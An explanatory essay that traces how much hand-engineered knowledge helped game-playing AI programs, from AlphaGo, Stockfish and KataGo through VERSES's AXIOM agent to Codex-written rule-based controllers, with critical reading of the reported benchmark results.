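In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling the empty points next to it, called its liberties. The number of liberties is an obvious feature to write by hand. *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (2014) measured how much such features helped a network predict human moves. The network predicted 36.77% of moves correctly with all its hand-made encodings and related techniques, and 33.45% without them. Adding back only the liberties raised accuracy to 34.48%.

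DeepMind's AlphaGo used features of this kind and also trained on human games. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, at a time when, as Plaat recalls, experts had expected to wait at least another ten years. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, received only the positions of the stones, including recent ones, and learned entirely from self-play. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe the training loop:

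1. A network looks at a position and outputs a probability p for each move and an estimate v of who will win.
2. A tree search uses the rules of Go to look ahead from that position. It tries moves that the network rates highly and counts how often it visits each one. The counts give new move probabilities π, which are usually better than p.
3. The program plays a whole game against itself this way and records the result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
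4. Training adjusts the network to reduce (z − v)² − π·log p, plus a small penalty on large weights.

The first term of the formula makes v a better forecast of the result, and the second moves p toward π. The exact rules keep the moves legal and also let the search find better moves than the network would choose alone. The network then learns to copy those moves.

AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, explain that the program is "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". However, DeepMind had built another version in between, AlphaGo Master, which used much the same new algorithm and network but kept the human games and features. The Elo ratings below, on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games, show how much this matters:

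| Version | Human games and features | Elo | Hardware during play |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | 3,144 | 176 GPUs |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 3,739 | 48 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 | 4 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | No | 5,185 | 4 TPUs |

AlphaGo Zero is rated 1,446 points above AlphaGo Lee, but AlphaGo Master had already gained 1,119 of those points with the human knowledge still in place. The new network design explains much of that gain. In a separate comparison, Silver and colleagues found that replacing the older convolutional network with a residual network, which has shortcuts between layers, added over 600 points. Merging the separate networks for moves and outcomes added about 600 more.

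The last 327 points may not come from removing human knowledge either, since this AlphaGo Zero had a larger network and trained for longer than the version that won 100–0. The evidence about the human games alone is better. A network with the same design that learned only to imitate human players predicted their moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within a day of training. The experiments also show that a program can do without the hand-written features, but not that those features had held AlphaGo back.

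Learning a feature can also take a long time. In Go, a ladder is a forced chase that can run across the whole board. Human beginners learn ladders early, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them only much later in training.

AlphaZero was built without another piece of Go knowledge, the symmetry of the board. A Go position keeps its value when the board is rotated or reflected, and AlphaGo Zero's designers had used this to get eight training examples from each position. Chess has no such symmetry, so Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, stopped using it. They used nearly identical settings for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), and trained a separate network for each game.

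AlphaZero's designers also list the knowledge they still gave the program: the complete rules, a grid-shaped input and output, a typical number of legal moves for setting the noise, and a maximum game length. The chess input has 119 layers of 8 × 8 numbers, which give the locations of each kind of piece in the last eight positions and record castling rights, repeated positions and moves without progress. The extra layers prevent aliasing, since two chessboards can look identical when castling is legal on only one of them. The designers could choose these layers correctly because the rules specify exactly which information matters.

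MuZero removed the rules from the search. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes how the program turns the observation into a hidden state and learns to predict what follows from each move. It still receives the list of legal moves for the actual position, but not for the positions it reaches during search. It matched AlphaZero at the board games, which showed that a learned model could replace the exact rules in planning, although people still wrote the tree search.

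### Stockfish drops its hand-written evaluation

Chess programmers kept hand-written features for longer. The 2016 version of Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, scored a position s with w·φ(s), the fixed-feature formula from learning theory. The features φ(s) included material, mobility, pawn structure and king safety, and the developers set the weights w partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning. Stockfish examined about 70 million positions per second and AlphaZero only 80,000, but AlphaZero won 28 games of their 100-game match and drew the other 72.

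In August 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network alongside the old evaluation, and the next release, Stockfish 12, was significantly stronger than any before it. The design is called NNUE, for "efficiently updatable neural network". A move usually changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the engine can update the first layer instead of recalculating it from scratch, which keeps the search fast.

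The network still relied on human knowledge. Its developers chose inputs that pair the king's square with the kind and square of another piece, which gives 64 × 10 × 64 = 40,960 yes-or-no features for each side. The early networks also learned from scores that Stockfish had computed with its hand-written evaluation and search, so some of the human knowledge in Stockfish passed into the networks' weights.

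By July 2023 Stockfish's developers no longer thought its old hand-written evaluation was worth maintaining. Their note, reproduced in *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux* (2023), describes it as probably the best of its kind, but "unimportant for the engine's strength". It made up roughly a quarter of the code. They had kept it partly because they hoped to get ideas from it for new network inputs or search improvements, but this never happened. In 2024, Stockfish 16.1 became the first official release without it. The search still contains many hand-written rules for skipping unpromising moves.

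### KataGo puts Go features back

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reintroduced Go-specific features. Its program, KataGo, starts from random play and uses no human games, but nine of the 18 values its network receives for each point on the board describe liberties, ladders or areas that are permanently safe.

KataGo also took far less computation to train. Wu estimates that AlphaZero's main Go run took about 41 TPU-years, and that ELF OpenGo, Facebook's copy of AlphaZero, took about 74 GPU-years. KataGo surpassed ELF after about 1.4 GPU-years, roughly a fiftieth of ELF's total.

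Only a small part of the saving comes from the Go features. Wu trained versions of KataGo for about two days each with one component missing, and estimated how much each component speeds up training:

| Component | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Predicting the final score and who will own each point | 1.65× |
| Letting the network combine information from the whole board | 1.60× |
| Go-specific features, plus two small shortcuts for ending games | 1.55× |
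| Mixing long and short searches | 1.37× |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30× |
| Forcing the search to try unusual moves, then removing the bad ones from the training data | 1.25× |

These factors multiply to 9.1. The features and shortcuts contribute a factor of 1.55, or 2.6 counting the predictions of score and ownership, which depend on how Go is scored. The other four factors come from general techniques and multiply to about 3.6. Wu suspects that the short runs understate the total, and attributes some of the remaining difference from ELF to engineering.

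Predicting ownership helps because it gives the network more to learn from. A lost game provides a single result, but the final board also shows which player controlled each of the 361 points. If the network misjudged one corner, the error signal identifies that corner.

KataGo's developers kept the features as they scaled up. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), later networks had trained for more than 15,000 GPU-days and still used hand-engineered inputs for ladders. That doesn't prove that the inputs made the final program stronger, because the developers could easily have kept them even if they didn't help.

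### The Bitter Lesson and its critics

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues from the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision that building researchers' knowledge into a system always helps at first. Later, progress stalls, and the breakthrough comes from search and learning with much more computing power. Sutton thinks this happens because computing keeps getting cheaper, while researchers plan as if the amount available were fixed. Building in knowledge doesn't have to conflict with using more computation, but in practice time spent on one is taken from the other. Sutton also thinks the world is too complicated for designers to describe, so they should supply only "meta-methods", general procedures that let an agent work out the details.

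KataGo's results help explain why this could be true. Its Go features gave a 1.55-fold speed-up, which is less than one doubling of computing power. If the price of computing halves every two years, waiting 15 months saves as much as those features do. Stockfish fits the pattern too, since decades of work on chess evaluation became unnecessary within three years of its first neural network.

The evidence that built-in knowledge eventually holds back progress is weaker. In backgammon, adding handcrafted features to a self-taught network made it stronger, and AlphaGo Master reached a superhuman level using human games and handcrafted features. Sutton also cites Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. It relied on massive search, but also, according to Silver and colleagues, on features handcrafted by human grandmasters.

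*Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (Marcus, 2018), written more than a year before Sutton's essay, responds to DeepMind's claim that AlphaGo Zero started as a blank slate. Marcus describes cognition as a function f(a, r, k, e) of built-in algorithms (a), built-in forms of representation (r), built-in knowledge (k) and experience (e). In a blank slate, r and k would be zero and a would be minimal. AlphaGo Zero had tree search, convolution, the board's structure, its symmetries and the rules built in. By this standard DQN was closer to a blank slate, because it was given no rules or game-specific representation and used neither symmetries nor tree search.

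This is a convincing reply to the blank-slate claim, but Marcus's predictions were less accurate. He expected that a system for both board games and Atari would need more built-in machinery than a system for either one, but MuZero soon handled both without being given the rules. He also doubted that such a program could change board size without retraining, but Wu trained a single KataGo network on boards from 9 × 9 to 19 × 19, although this took deliberate design. Still, every program from AlphaGo to MuZero kept convolution and tree search.

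Brooks answered Sutton within a week in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that learning moves human ingenuity elsewhere instead of removing it. People design the network, choose the training procedure and collect the data, so a fair comparison has to count everything each approach requires. AlphaGo Zero supports this point, since two changes to its network each added around 600 Elo points. Brooks also expected slower improvements in chips and rising power use to make Sutton's approach impractical, but AI developers have since enormously increased the computing power they use.

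Sutton and Brooks are partly talking about different kinds of ingenuity. Residual networks came from image recognition and then helped in Go, chess and shogi, while a king-safety feature is useless outside chess-like games. Sutton's advice is therefore most convincing when a designer can choose between work that helps with one task and work that helps with many. It is less useful to someone who needs a working program now and can't afford 5,000 TPUs.

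In a 2025 talk about OaK, a proposed design for a general agent, Sutton distinguished between design time and run time. At design time, people should supply only general methods for learning and planning, and nothing specific to the agent's world. The agent should acquire everything else at run time, including its features and its dynamics model, and should never stop learning. AlphaZero doesn't meet this standard because its designers supplied the rules and the input layers, and its weights no longer change once training ends.

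### What carries over from board games

Success in board games is limited evidence of how well a learning program would do at other tasks, because board games give it several advantages. One is that it can play a huge number of practice games. AlphaZero trained on 21 million games of Go. At about 200 moves per game, a robot making one real move per second would need more than 130 years to play them. AlphaZero also ran 800 simulations to choose each move, all of them exact. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018), the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn says that results like these all come from "settings where you can perfectly simulate the world". Simulators can teach a robot arm basic movements, but they miss details of touch that matter for screwing on a bottle cap.

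Tesauro had made a similar point in 1995. A backgammon program chooses its next position from a list, so it doesn't have to learn what its actions do. It can generate unlimited experience, while a program that trades shares has only a fixed amount of historical data. Games also have an unambiguous goal, scored as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but nobody has an equally simple formula for good driving.

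Some of the human help returned in programs for harder games. DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, a war game in which players can't see the whole map, outranked 99.8% of active players in 2019, but it began by imitating human games. Formal mathematics, by contrast, has exact rules that a computer can check, and DeepMind adapted AlphaZero's method to build AlphaProof, which solved olympiad problems in 2024. So the method can work outside games, but it seems to depend on rules that are exact and take little computation to apply.

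Board games also come with perception already solved. AlphaZero's input gives the exact position of each pawn, so it never has to find one in a photograph. To get equivalent input, a Breakout agent would need an error-free object detector that also reported everything relevant that the screen doesn't show. Even the "image of the Go board" that MuZero receives consists of exact grids of stones. The "knowledge-free" board-game programs therefore provide little evidence about whether an agent can learn what to look for.

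MuZero's Atari results are better evidence on that question because in those games it learned both perception and dynamics from the screen. To reach its best-known Atari scores, it trained on 20 billion frames per game, or more than ten years of continuous play.

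## AXIOM: an agent with engineered objects and motion

AXIOM, which the company VERSES released in May 2025, learns simple arcade games from pixels, whereas board-game programs receive the exact position of every piece. It has only 10,000 steps to learn each game and contains no neural network. Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues (2025) decided in advance what counts as an object and what form its motion can take. During play, the agent works out which objects a game contains and how they behave. Most of the numbers inside AXIOM have a plain meaning, such as an object's width, so it is unusually easy to see what the designers supplied and what the program learned.

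### From pixels to predictions

One of the test games, Impact, is a version of Breakout. Each frame passes through four modules.

The first module finds objects. AXIOM treats each pixel of the frame as five numbers: its column, its row, and its amounts of red, green and blue. It describes an object with ten numbers: position (two), colour (three), velocity (two), width and height (two), and a counter for how long the object has been out of sight. A pixel most probably belongs to the object k for which

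(pixel position − p_k)² / e_k + (pixel colour − c_k)² / σ_k

is smallest. Here p_k, c_k and e_k are the object's position, colour and extent, and σ_k sets how much its colour may vary. (The full formula is a probability and has a few more terms, one of which penalises very large objects.) If a pixel fits none of the objects well, AXIOM creates a new object there, up to a limit of 32.

This method doesn't require anyone to look up the ball's colour first, as writing a detector by hand does. But AXIOM still assumes that an object has a single colour and that only position and size matter about its shape.

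The second module sorts objects into types by colour and size. The ball and the paddle become different types, while bricks of the same colour and size share one. AXIOM applies what it learns about one object to others of the same type, so it doesn't have to learn about each brick separately.

The third module is the switching linear dynamical system mentioned earlier, a library of linear rules of motion. Under rule l, an object's next state is

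x_t = D_l · x_{t−1} + b_l,

where D_l is a table of numbers and b_l a list of constants. In free flight, for example, the new position is the old position plus the velocity. A bounce off the paddle reverses the vertical speed, and gravity adds a constant to it. When no rule fits what an object has just done, AXIOM adds a new one, up to a limit of 500, and never revises it. All objects share the library, so a rule for falling that AXIOM learned from one object also works for the next.

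The fourth module predicts which rule will apply. For each moving object, AXIOM records a snapshot of the situation:

- the object's type, position and velocity
- the type of the nearest object, and how far away it is horizontally and vertically
- the agent's action, the reward, and the motion rule that applied

It groups similar snapshots into clusters, up to 5,000 of them. To make a prediction, it compares the current situation with every cluster m:

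P(rule l) = Σ (match with cluster m) × (how often rule l applied in cluster m).

Suppose the ball is falling just above the paddle. If this situation matches a "ball meets paddle" cluster with weight 0.9 and a "free flight" cluster with weight 0.1, AXIOM predicts a bounce with probability 0.9. The clusters also predict rewards, such as −1 when the ball reaches the bottom of the screen.

AXIOM can start a cluster from a single event, but that cluster covers only one spot on the screen. So every 500 frames, AXIOM tries merging pairs of similar clusters, and it keeps a merger if it still predicts motion and reward at least as well as before. After the player has missed the ball in a few different columns, AXIOM can merge the clusters from those misses into a general rule about the bottom edge.

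AXIOM keeps this manageable by considering only the nearest object. The 2026 survey *World Models* notes that object-based models scale poorly when they represent every pair of objects, and 32 objects form 496 pairs. Ignoring the other objects causes some aliasing, since AXIOM can't tell apart two situations that differ only in what the second-nearest object is.

### Choosing actions by active inference

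AXIOM chooses actions with the rollout loop described earlier, using 512 action sequences of 32 steps each. It scores them according to *active inference*, a theory from neuroscience in which perception and action both serve to reduce "free energy", a measure of how badly the agent's model accounts for what it observes. The score is the sum of (predicted reward + 0.1 × information gain) over the steps of a rollout, with later steps counting slightly less. Information gain is the amount AXIOM expects to learn about how objects behave, so the score rewards exploration directly. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) argues that this approach spares designers from writing a new cost function for every problem, but someone still has to specify the agent's goals. In AXIOM, the games supply rewards of +1 and −1, and the designers chose the weight of 0.1.

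### What the designers fixed

The division of labour looks like this:

| Part | Fixed by the designers | Learned during play |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | An object is a patch of one colour with a position, width and height | How many objects there are and where they are |
| Types | Colour and size determine the type | How many types there are and what each looks like |
| Motion | Every rule is linear, and all objects share the rules | How many rules there are and the numbers in them |
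| Interactions | Only the nearest object matters, and only the listed features | Which situations lead to which motion or reward |
| Planning | The search method, the 32-step horizon and the weight on information | Nothing, although the forecasts improve |

The designers also made less obvious choices. For example, AXIOM ignores stationary objects when it updates its types, motions and interactions, and it assumes that a visible object has a 1% chance of disappearing in each frame.

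AXIOM has to learn more than EMPA, because nobody gives it a list of objects or of possible interactions. But the meanings of AXIOM's features are fixed. It can learn that a game contains three red objects, but it can't learn to represent an object as striped or as pointing to the left, because none of the ten numbers could record that.

### Ten games built on the same assumptions

VERSES tested AXIOM on Gameworld 10k, a set of ten games that its own researchers created with help from a language model. Several resemble well-known games. Bounce is like Pong, Cross is like Freeway, and Explode is like Kaboom!, in which the player catches falling bombs in a bucket. VERSES's blog post *AXIOM* equates the 10,000-step limit with about 12 minutes of human play.

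The competitors were BBF, which learns from pixels without a dynamics model, and DreamerV3, which learns a dynamics model with a neural network. Each agent played each game ten times from different random starting points. The table gives the average total reward over 10,000 steps:

| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 |
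| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 |

AXIOM has a large lead in Explode, Fruits, Gold and Hunt. In Hunt, where the player collects good items and avoids bad ones, BBF and DreamerV3 had learned almost nothing after 10,000 steps. When Heins and colleagues let them continue to 100,000 steps, BBF reached about the score that AXIOM had after 10,000, and DreamerV3 still made no measurable progress.

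The paper also claims that AXIOM's average reward is higher than or on par with both competitors' in every game, but in its own table AXIOM has the lowest average in Cross and Drive. The Drive result is unlikely to be chance, because scores there typically varied by only 4 to 6 points between runs and AXIOM was 12 points behind BBF. In Impact, AXIOM's 21-point lead over DreamerV3 could easily be chance, since DreamerV3's scores varied by 83 points.

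The agents also received images at different resolutions: the full 210 × 160 pixels for AXIOM, 84 × 84 for BBF and 96 × 96 for DreamerV3. At BBF's resolution, a sprite of 4 × 4 pixels shrinks to about 2 × 2. Heins and colleagues reasonably followed the published settings for BBF and DreamerV3, but some of the difference in performance could come from the images.

A bigger problem for the comparison is how closely the games match the agent. VERSES lists rules that all ten games follow, and most of them correspond to something built into AXIOM:

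| Rule in all ten games | Assumption in AXIOM |
|---|---|
| Every sprite is a shape of a single colour | An object has one colour |
| Objects move in a piecewise linear way | Motion rules are linear |
| Objects interact only at close range, with at most one interaction per frame | Only the nearest object matters |
| Points arrive in the same step as the event that earns them | The current situation predicts the reward |

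VERSES acknowledges in its post that the researchers designed the games to suit core priors, their name for general assumptions like these. They compare these priors to the core knowledge that psychologists attribute to infants. The post also says that AXIOM's success "stems precisely from this alignment" between the priors and the games. The researchers avoided Atari partly because of its quirks. In Kaboom!, for example, the counter for missed bombs changes long after the player misses them, and in Pong the ball periodically disappears. Those quirks have little to do with physics, but an agent that plays games not designed around it has to cope with them, as DQN did.

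The results are therefore good evidence that an agent learns very quickly when its assumptions are right, though they provide little evidence about how often those assumptions would be right elsewhere.

### What the individual parts are worth

To find out which parts mattered, Heins and colleagues changed AXIOM in three ways. They set the interaction distance by hand for each game, switched off the merging of clusters, or removed information gain from the planner's score. Six of the ten games show the main effects:

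| Game | Standard AXIOM | Distance set by hand | No merging | No information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounce | 27 | 34 | 8 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −18 | −34 | −7 |
| Drive | −49 | −22 | −67 | −32 |
| Explode | 180 | 234 | 165 | 190 |
| Gold | 190 | 189 | 45 | 207 |
| Hunt | 206 | 231 | 48 | 216 |

The interaction distance is how close two objects have to be before one can affect the other. Standard AXIOM receives the distance to the nearest object as a feature and has to learn from experience when it matters. In the hand-set version, a person chooses the interaction distance for each game. This raised the average score in nine of the ten games. In Explode, the score rose by 30%, and in Drive, AXIOM went from last place to first.

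This directly measures how much one engineered number can help, but the hand-set version also removes the distance from the agent's features, which leaves it with less to learn. Any practice games the researchers used to find a good cutoff do not count toward the 10,000 steps. The paper's appendix gives the same cutoff, 1.25, for both groups of games it lists. This is probably a misprint, so it's unclear how much the cutoffs differed.

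The improvement in Cross, from −68 to −18, is especially hard to interpret because a higher score can mean that the agent has stopped trying to cross the road. The player earns a point for crossing and loses one for each collision with a car. The best average, −7, came from the version without information gain, which hit a few cars and then stopped trying to cross.

Merging had the largest effect in Gold and Hunt, where the player moves freely around the screen. Without it, AXIOM has to learn about each place separately, and its scores fell by about three quarters. Much of its advantage in those games therefore comes from a general learning method, not from the definition of an object. But even without merging, AXIOM scored 45 and 48, well ahead of both competitors.

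Information gain is the most distinctive part of active inference, but it was not the source of AXIOM's success on these ten games. Removing it raised the average score in eight of them, although many of the differences are small. Heins and colleagues explain that collisions with dangerous objects are informative at first, so an agent that seeks information collides with them more often. They expect information gain to be more useful in games where rewards are hard to find.

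Giving AXIOM's list of objects to BBF or DreamerV3 would have shown more about hand-written perception, but Heins and colleagues did not run that test. If one of those agents had then learned Hunt almost as quickly as AXIOM, most of the credit would belong to the object features. Their comparison instead changes the perception, the dynamics model, the planner and the image size all at once.

AXIOM has 0.3 to 1.6 million parameters, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. It updates its model in about 18 milliseconds per step, but planning takes another 252 to 534 milliseconds. BBF does not plan and needs about 135 milliseconds per step in total. AXIOM needs less experience in the game partly because it does more computation between actions.

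### Changing the colours

Heins and colleagues also changed the games' appearance halfway through, at step 5,000. In one version, squares became circles and triangles. This had little effect on AXIOM, because the new shapes were similar enough in colour and size for it to classify them as the old types.

In the other version, every sprite and the background changed colour, and AXIOM's score often dropped before recovering. It dropped because three of the five numbers that determine an object's type describe colour, and everything AXIOM has learned about interactions depends on the type. In Explode, it classified the recoloured bucket and bombs as new types of object. It also misidentified the bomber, which was now yellow, as the player's bucket.

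The researchers then had AXIOM identify objects by shape alone when the colours changed, and match them to the types it had already learned. This prevented the drop in some games, including Explode. It made no difference in Hunt, where rewards and obstacles have the same shape, or in Fruits, where fruits and rocks do.

The hint is possible because AXIOM's features have plain meanings. A person can find the three numbers for colour and switch them off, which would be much harder in DreamerV3. But the person had to know that the colours had changed and the shapes had not, so the recovery in Explode does not show that AXIOM can work this out without help.

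DreamerV3 and BBF were not obviously worse at this test. DreamerV3's performance also dropped and recovered in some games, and BBF's seemed unaffected, perhaps because it had not yet learned enough for a drop to show. VERSES presents AXIOM's result more favourably than the paper does, writing that after a change of colour "the policy hardly falters".

### How general the priors are

VERSES argues that AXIOM's priors are few and abstract. The priors are that the world contains separate objects that move in simple ways and rarely interact, but they do not specify which objects or which interactions. The company adds that many real tasks have the same regularities. The results give this argument some support, since the standard version of AXIOM used the same settings for all ten games. A program like Gulrez and Mansell's, which steers a paddle toward a ball, would be useless in most of them.

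Still, the priors are much more specific than those of a convolutional network. A car with dark windows breaks the assumption that an object has one colour, so AXIOM would probably split it into several objects. Crowded screens are also difficult because AXIOM's limit is 32 objects, while the Atari game Battle Zone has hundreds of single-colour patches per frame. The designers could raise the limit, but each frame would then take longer to process.

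Heins and colleagues acknowledge that the main weakness is that the priors are "engineered rather than discovered autonomously". They leave Atari and Minecraft to future work and hope that later agents will infer suitable priors from data. A VERSES post describes two possible steps toward this. One is to group single-colour patches into larger objects, which the post illustrates with a version of Explode that has multicoloured sprites. The other is to turn the priors into preferences that the agent can override when the data contradict them.

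Progress on these plans seems to have been slow. In November 2025, Da Costa and colleagues, a group that includes VERSES researchers, reviewed AXIOM's results and described them as competitive with neural networks, a more modest claim than the original. They listed transfer to new tasks and generalisation to unfamiliar conditions as future work, and wrote that the approach still needs testing in higher-dimensional environments.

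### Checks by other researchers

VERSES publishes a validation report, *Verses' AXIOM* (Deshpande, Chauhan and Agrawal, 2025), on its website. VERSES credits the validation to an "independent third-party lab", which stretches the term, because two of the report's three authors worked for the consultancy Soothsayer Analytics and the third was a research assistant at VERSES. The report is still useful evidence that the original numbers are reproducible. In ten new runs per game, AXIOM's averages were all within a few points of the published ones.

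The new runs also confirm AXIOM's weaknesses. DreamerV3 scored higher in Cross (−29 against −67), Drive (−39 against −49) and Impact (204 against 188). Deshpande and colleagues call its advantage in Drive marginal, but the 10-point gap is at least twice the variation in either agent's scores between runs. They did not test BBF. They also used the same ten games, so the validation cannot show whether AXIOM would do well on games someone else designed.

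The company's publicity makes the test sound broader than it was. VERSES's *Active Inference Research* lists a press release that calls Gameworld 10k an "Atari Challenge", although none of its ten games is an Atari game.

Researchers outside VERSES have continued to work on active inference with simpler tasks. Kaul, Klar and colleagues (2026) write in *JAXbounce* that researchers still mostly test such agents in environments with very few dimensions. Their benchmark, from the University of Glasgow, is a Pong-like game in which a bat has to catch a falling ball. They did not test AXIOM, and their agents receive the equations of motion for both the ball and the bat. The agent that plays from images also needs a neural network trained beforehand on 30,000 images labelled with the correct positions. Even with this help, when the ball fell at an angle and an unknown speed, that agent caught it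 in 83% of trials with clean images of 16 × 16 pixels and in only 33% with images of 64 × 64.

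## Controllers and features written by coding agents

AXIOM can't represent a striped object until somebody rewrites part of the program. Language models can now do that kind of rewriting. A coding agent writes a detector and some rules, plays the game, uses the record of play to work out what went wrong, and edits the code. The result is a *programmatic policy*, ordinary readable code that turns observations into actions. Its features are as explicit as hand-written ones.

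### Weng's loop

*Learning Beyond Gradients* (Weng, 2026) describes a series of experiments that began as routine maintenance of EnvPool, a library of game environments. Weng, who maintains the library, wanted to test that the games behaved correctly. Running a neural network for every test took too many resources, so Weng asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to write rule-based players.

A plain request for a program that solves Breakout produced a mediocre one. A low score could mean that the detector was wrong, that the actions did something unexpected, or that the strategy was poor, and nothing told the agent which. Weng then asked for a whole process instead of a single program:

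1. Try the actions and record how the observation changes.
2. Write detectors that compute features such as the ball's position.
3. Write a policy and play full games with it.
4. Log each score with the number of environment steps used, and save a video.
5. Look for the cause of each failure in the logs and the video.
6. Edit the code, simplify it, and rerun old tests to check that nothing else broke.

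Weng calls this heuristic learning. Whatever the agent learns goes into the code, the tests and the notes. Nobody trains a network, and the language model's weights stay the same.

According to Weng, rule-based systems declined mainly because they were too expensive to maintain. A programmer adds a rule to fix one case and breaks another, and after enough repairs nobody dares delete any rules. XCON needed constant upkeep of this sort. If a coding agent can do the upkeep cheaply, many rules that were once a burden become worth keeping.

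Weng expects a limit that depends on how many connected rules, tests and past decisions the agent has to consider in one edit. A tidy program of 500 lines may be easier to maintain than 80 lines that all affect each other. Like a neural network, the agent can also lose old abilities when it adds new ones, but it can guard against this by writing a test for each old ability.

The argument fits the history of expert systems such as XCON, which had to keep up with a changing product line. Weng's experiments don't really test it, because each controller plays one game that never changes.

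### Breakout, edit by edit

Codex began by finding the ball, paddle and bricks by colour. It then located them in the console's memory, much as the OCAtari researchers had done. The first controller took the positions from memory, predicted where the ball would land, and scored 99. Four later versions show what the edits added:

| Score | Problem | Edit |
|---|---|---|
| 387 | Low score from the first version | Set to zero an offset that was apparently meant for digging a tunnel |
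| 507 | The ball followed a repeating path and hit no new bricks | After 1,024 steps without a point, aim up to 12 pixels to the side of the landing point |
| 839 | The paddle ran too far ahead of fast, low balls | Aim three steps ahead of such balls instead of six |
| 864 | Late in the game, the sideways offset pulled the paddle away from the ball | Shrink the offset as the ball gets close, and allow for the paddle's one-step delay |

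The maximum score is 864, because the game has two walls of bricks and each wall is worth 432 points. The final version reached this score in all three test games.

The version that scored 387 was already good at returning the ball, and making it more accurate would not have helped. Codex looked at the video and the last few dozen steps of the log and found that the program was getting stuck. Gulrez and Mansell's hand-written program got stuck in the same way, and it usually lost a life when it tried to escape by moving randomly. Codex's remedy is more careful. When the ball is fewer than eight steps from landing, the last edit multiplies the offset by the number of steps left divided by eight. A 12-pixel offset therefore shrinks to 6 pixels with four steps to go and reaches zero as the ball arrives.

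Codex later replaced the memory reader with colour detectors, so that the controller used only the image. This version scored 310, then 428, and reached 864 in its seventh game, after 14,504 steps. Weng warns against describing this as learning Breakout from images in 14,504 steps. Codex had already worked out the geometry and how to escape repeating paths using game memory, and that earlier version had taken 43,303 steps to reach 387. The 14,504 steps were used only to replace the perception, φ, when a good policy already existed.

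Perception mattered more in VizDoom, a first-person game. In a simple task where the player collects a medical kit, a controller that received object information from the game scored about 1.01 on average. The version that received only the screen and the player's health averaged 0.94 over ten games, with a low of 0.29.

### A walking robot and its simulated steps

Ant, the simulated four-legged robot, has eight joints to control. Weng told Codex not to train a neural network but didn't suggest a method. Codex chose a rhythmic gait, in which each joint follows a wave and the left and right legs move in opposite phase. It then added feedback to keep the robot straight and made the waves more detailed, which brought the average score to 3,162.

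The next large improvement came from planning. The program runs the rollout loop described earlier in a local copy of the MuJoCo simulator, trying small random corrections to the gait rather than planning from scratch.

| Version | Score | Environment steps logged so far |
|---|---|---|
| First rhythmic gait | 2,292 | 5,000 |
| Gait with more detailed waves | 3,162 | 50,000 |
| First version with planning | 3,636 | 62,000 |
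| Faster gait and larger corrections | 5,759 | 95,000 |
| Gait that adapts to speed | 6,146 | 106,300 |

The last score comes from a single episode, and Weng's rerun over five episodes averaged 6,006.

The logged step count appears to leave out the steps simulated inside the planner. The first planning version tried 32 plans of 6 steps at every move, or up to 192 simulated steps per move. An episode of 1,000 moves could therefore use 192,000 simulated steps, but the log shows a running total of only 62,000 after that trial. A later setting tried 48 plans of 8 steps, or up to 384 simulated steps per move.

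Weng says the final score is in the range of common deep reinforcement learning results. Standard methods don't have a simulator to plan with, so the gait's score of 3,162 is the fairer one to compare with theirs. The planning result is still useful to an engineer who has an accurate simulator. The same combination of gait and planning averaged 11,837 on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner.

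### Fifty-seven Atari games

Breakout and Ant could have been lucky choices, so Weng ran the same process on 57 Atari games without giving hints along the way. Codex worked on each game six times, three with images and three with the console's memory, for a total of 342 runs. The instructions banned using neural networks and reading the games' source code.

The comparison uses a human-normalised score, where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player's score. After about a million environment steps, Codex's median score over the games was 0.32 with images and 0.26 with memory, well ahead of PPO. PPO had caught up by about ten million steps, when two versions of it scored about 0.88 and 0.92, compared with 0.81 for Codex with images and 0.59 with memory.

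Counting only the better type of input for each game, Weng also reports 0.83 for Codex, against 0.80 and 0.98 for the two versions of PPO. The version that scores 0.80 here scores 0.88 in the other comparison, so small differences mean little. A further figure for Codex, 1.18, uses the best of the six runs for each game, which favours Codex because it includes lucky runs and leaves out unlucky ones.

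Results for individual games varied widely around these medians. Codex's rules did relatively well in Asterix, Bowling and Tennis, while PPO was far better in Atlantis, Video Pinball and Road Runner. The games had no random repeats of the player's actions. Such repeats badly hurt Norton's random-filter agents in Breakout, so Codex's programs need to be tested with them too.

Montezuma's Revenge was the clearest failure. The player has to cross several rooms full of hazards, and points are rare. One run scored 400, but its program is a recorded route of 86 blocks of actions. It hardly responds to the screen, so it would probably fail if something moved at a different moment. Weng concludes that such games need programs that can search, remember and recover from mistakes, all of which a list of if-then rules does poorly.

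Weng also can't imagine an agent solving ImageNet with Python code that uses no neural network. A Breakout ball has one colour and one shape, but nobody knows how to write rules that separate hundreds of kinds of animals and objects in photographs. For robots, Weng therefore proposes small neural networks for perception and agent-written rules for much of the rest.

### Writing a policy or writing a world model

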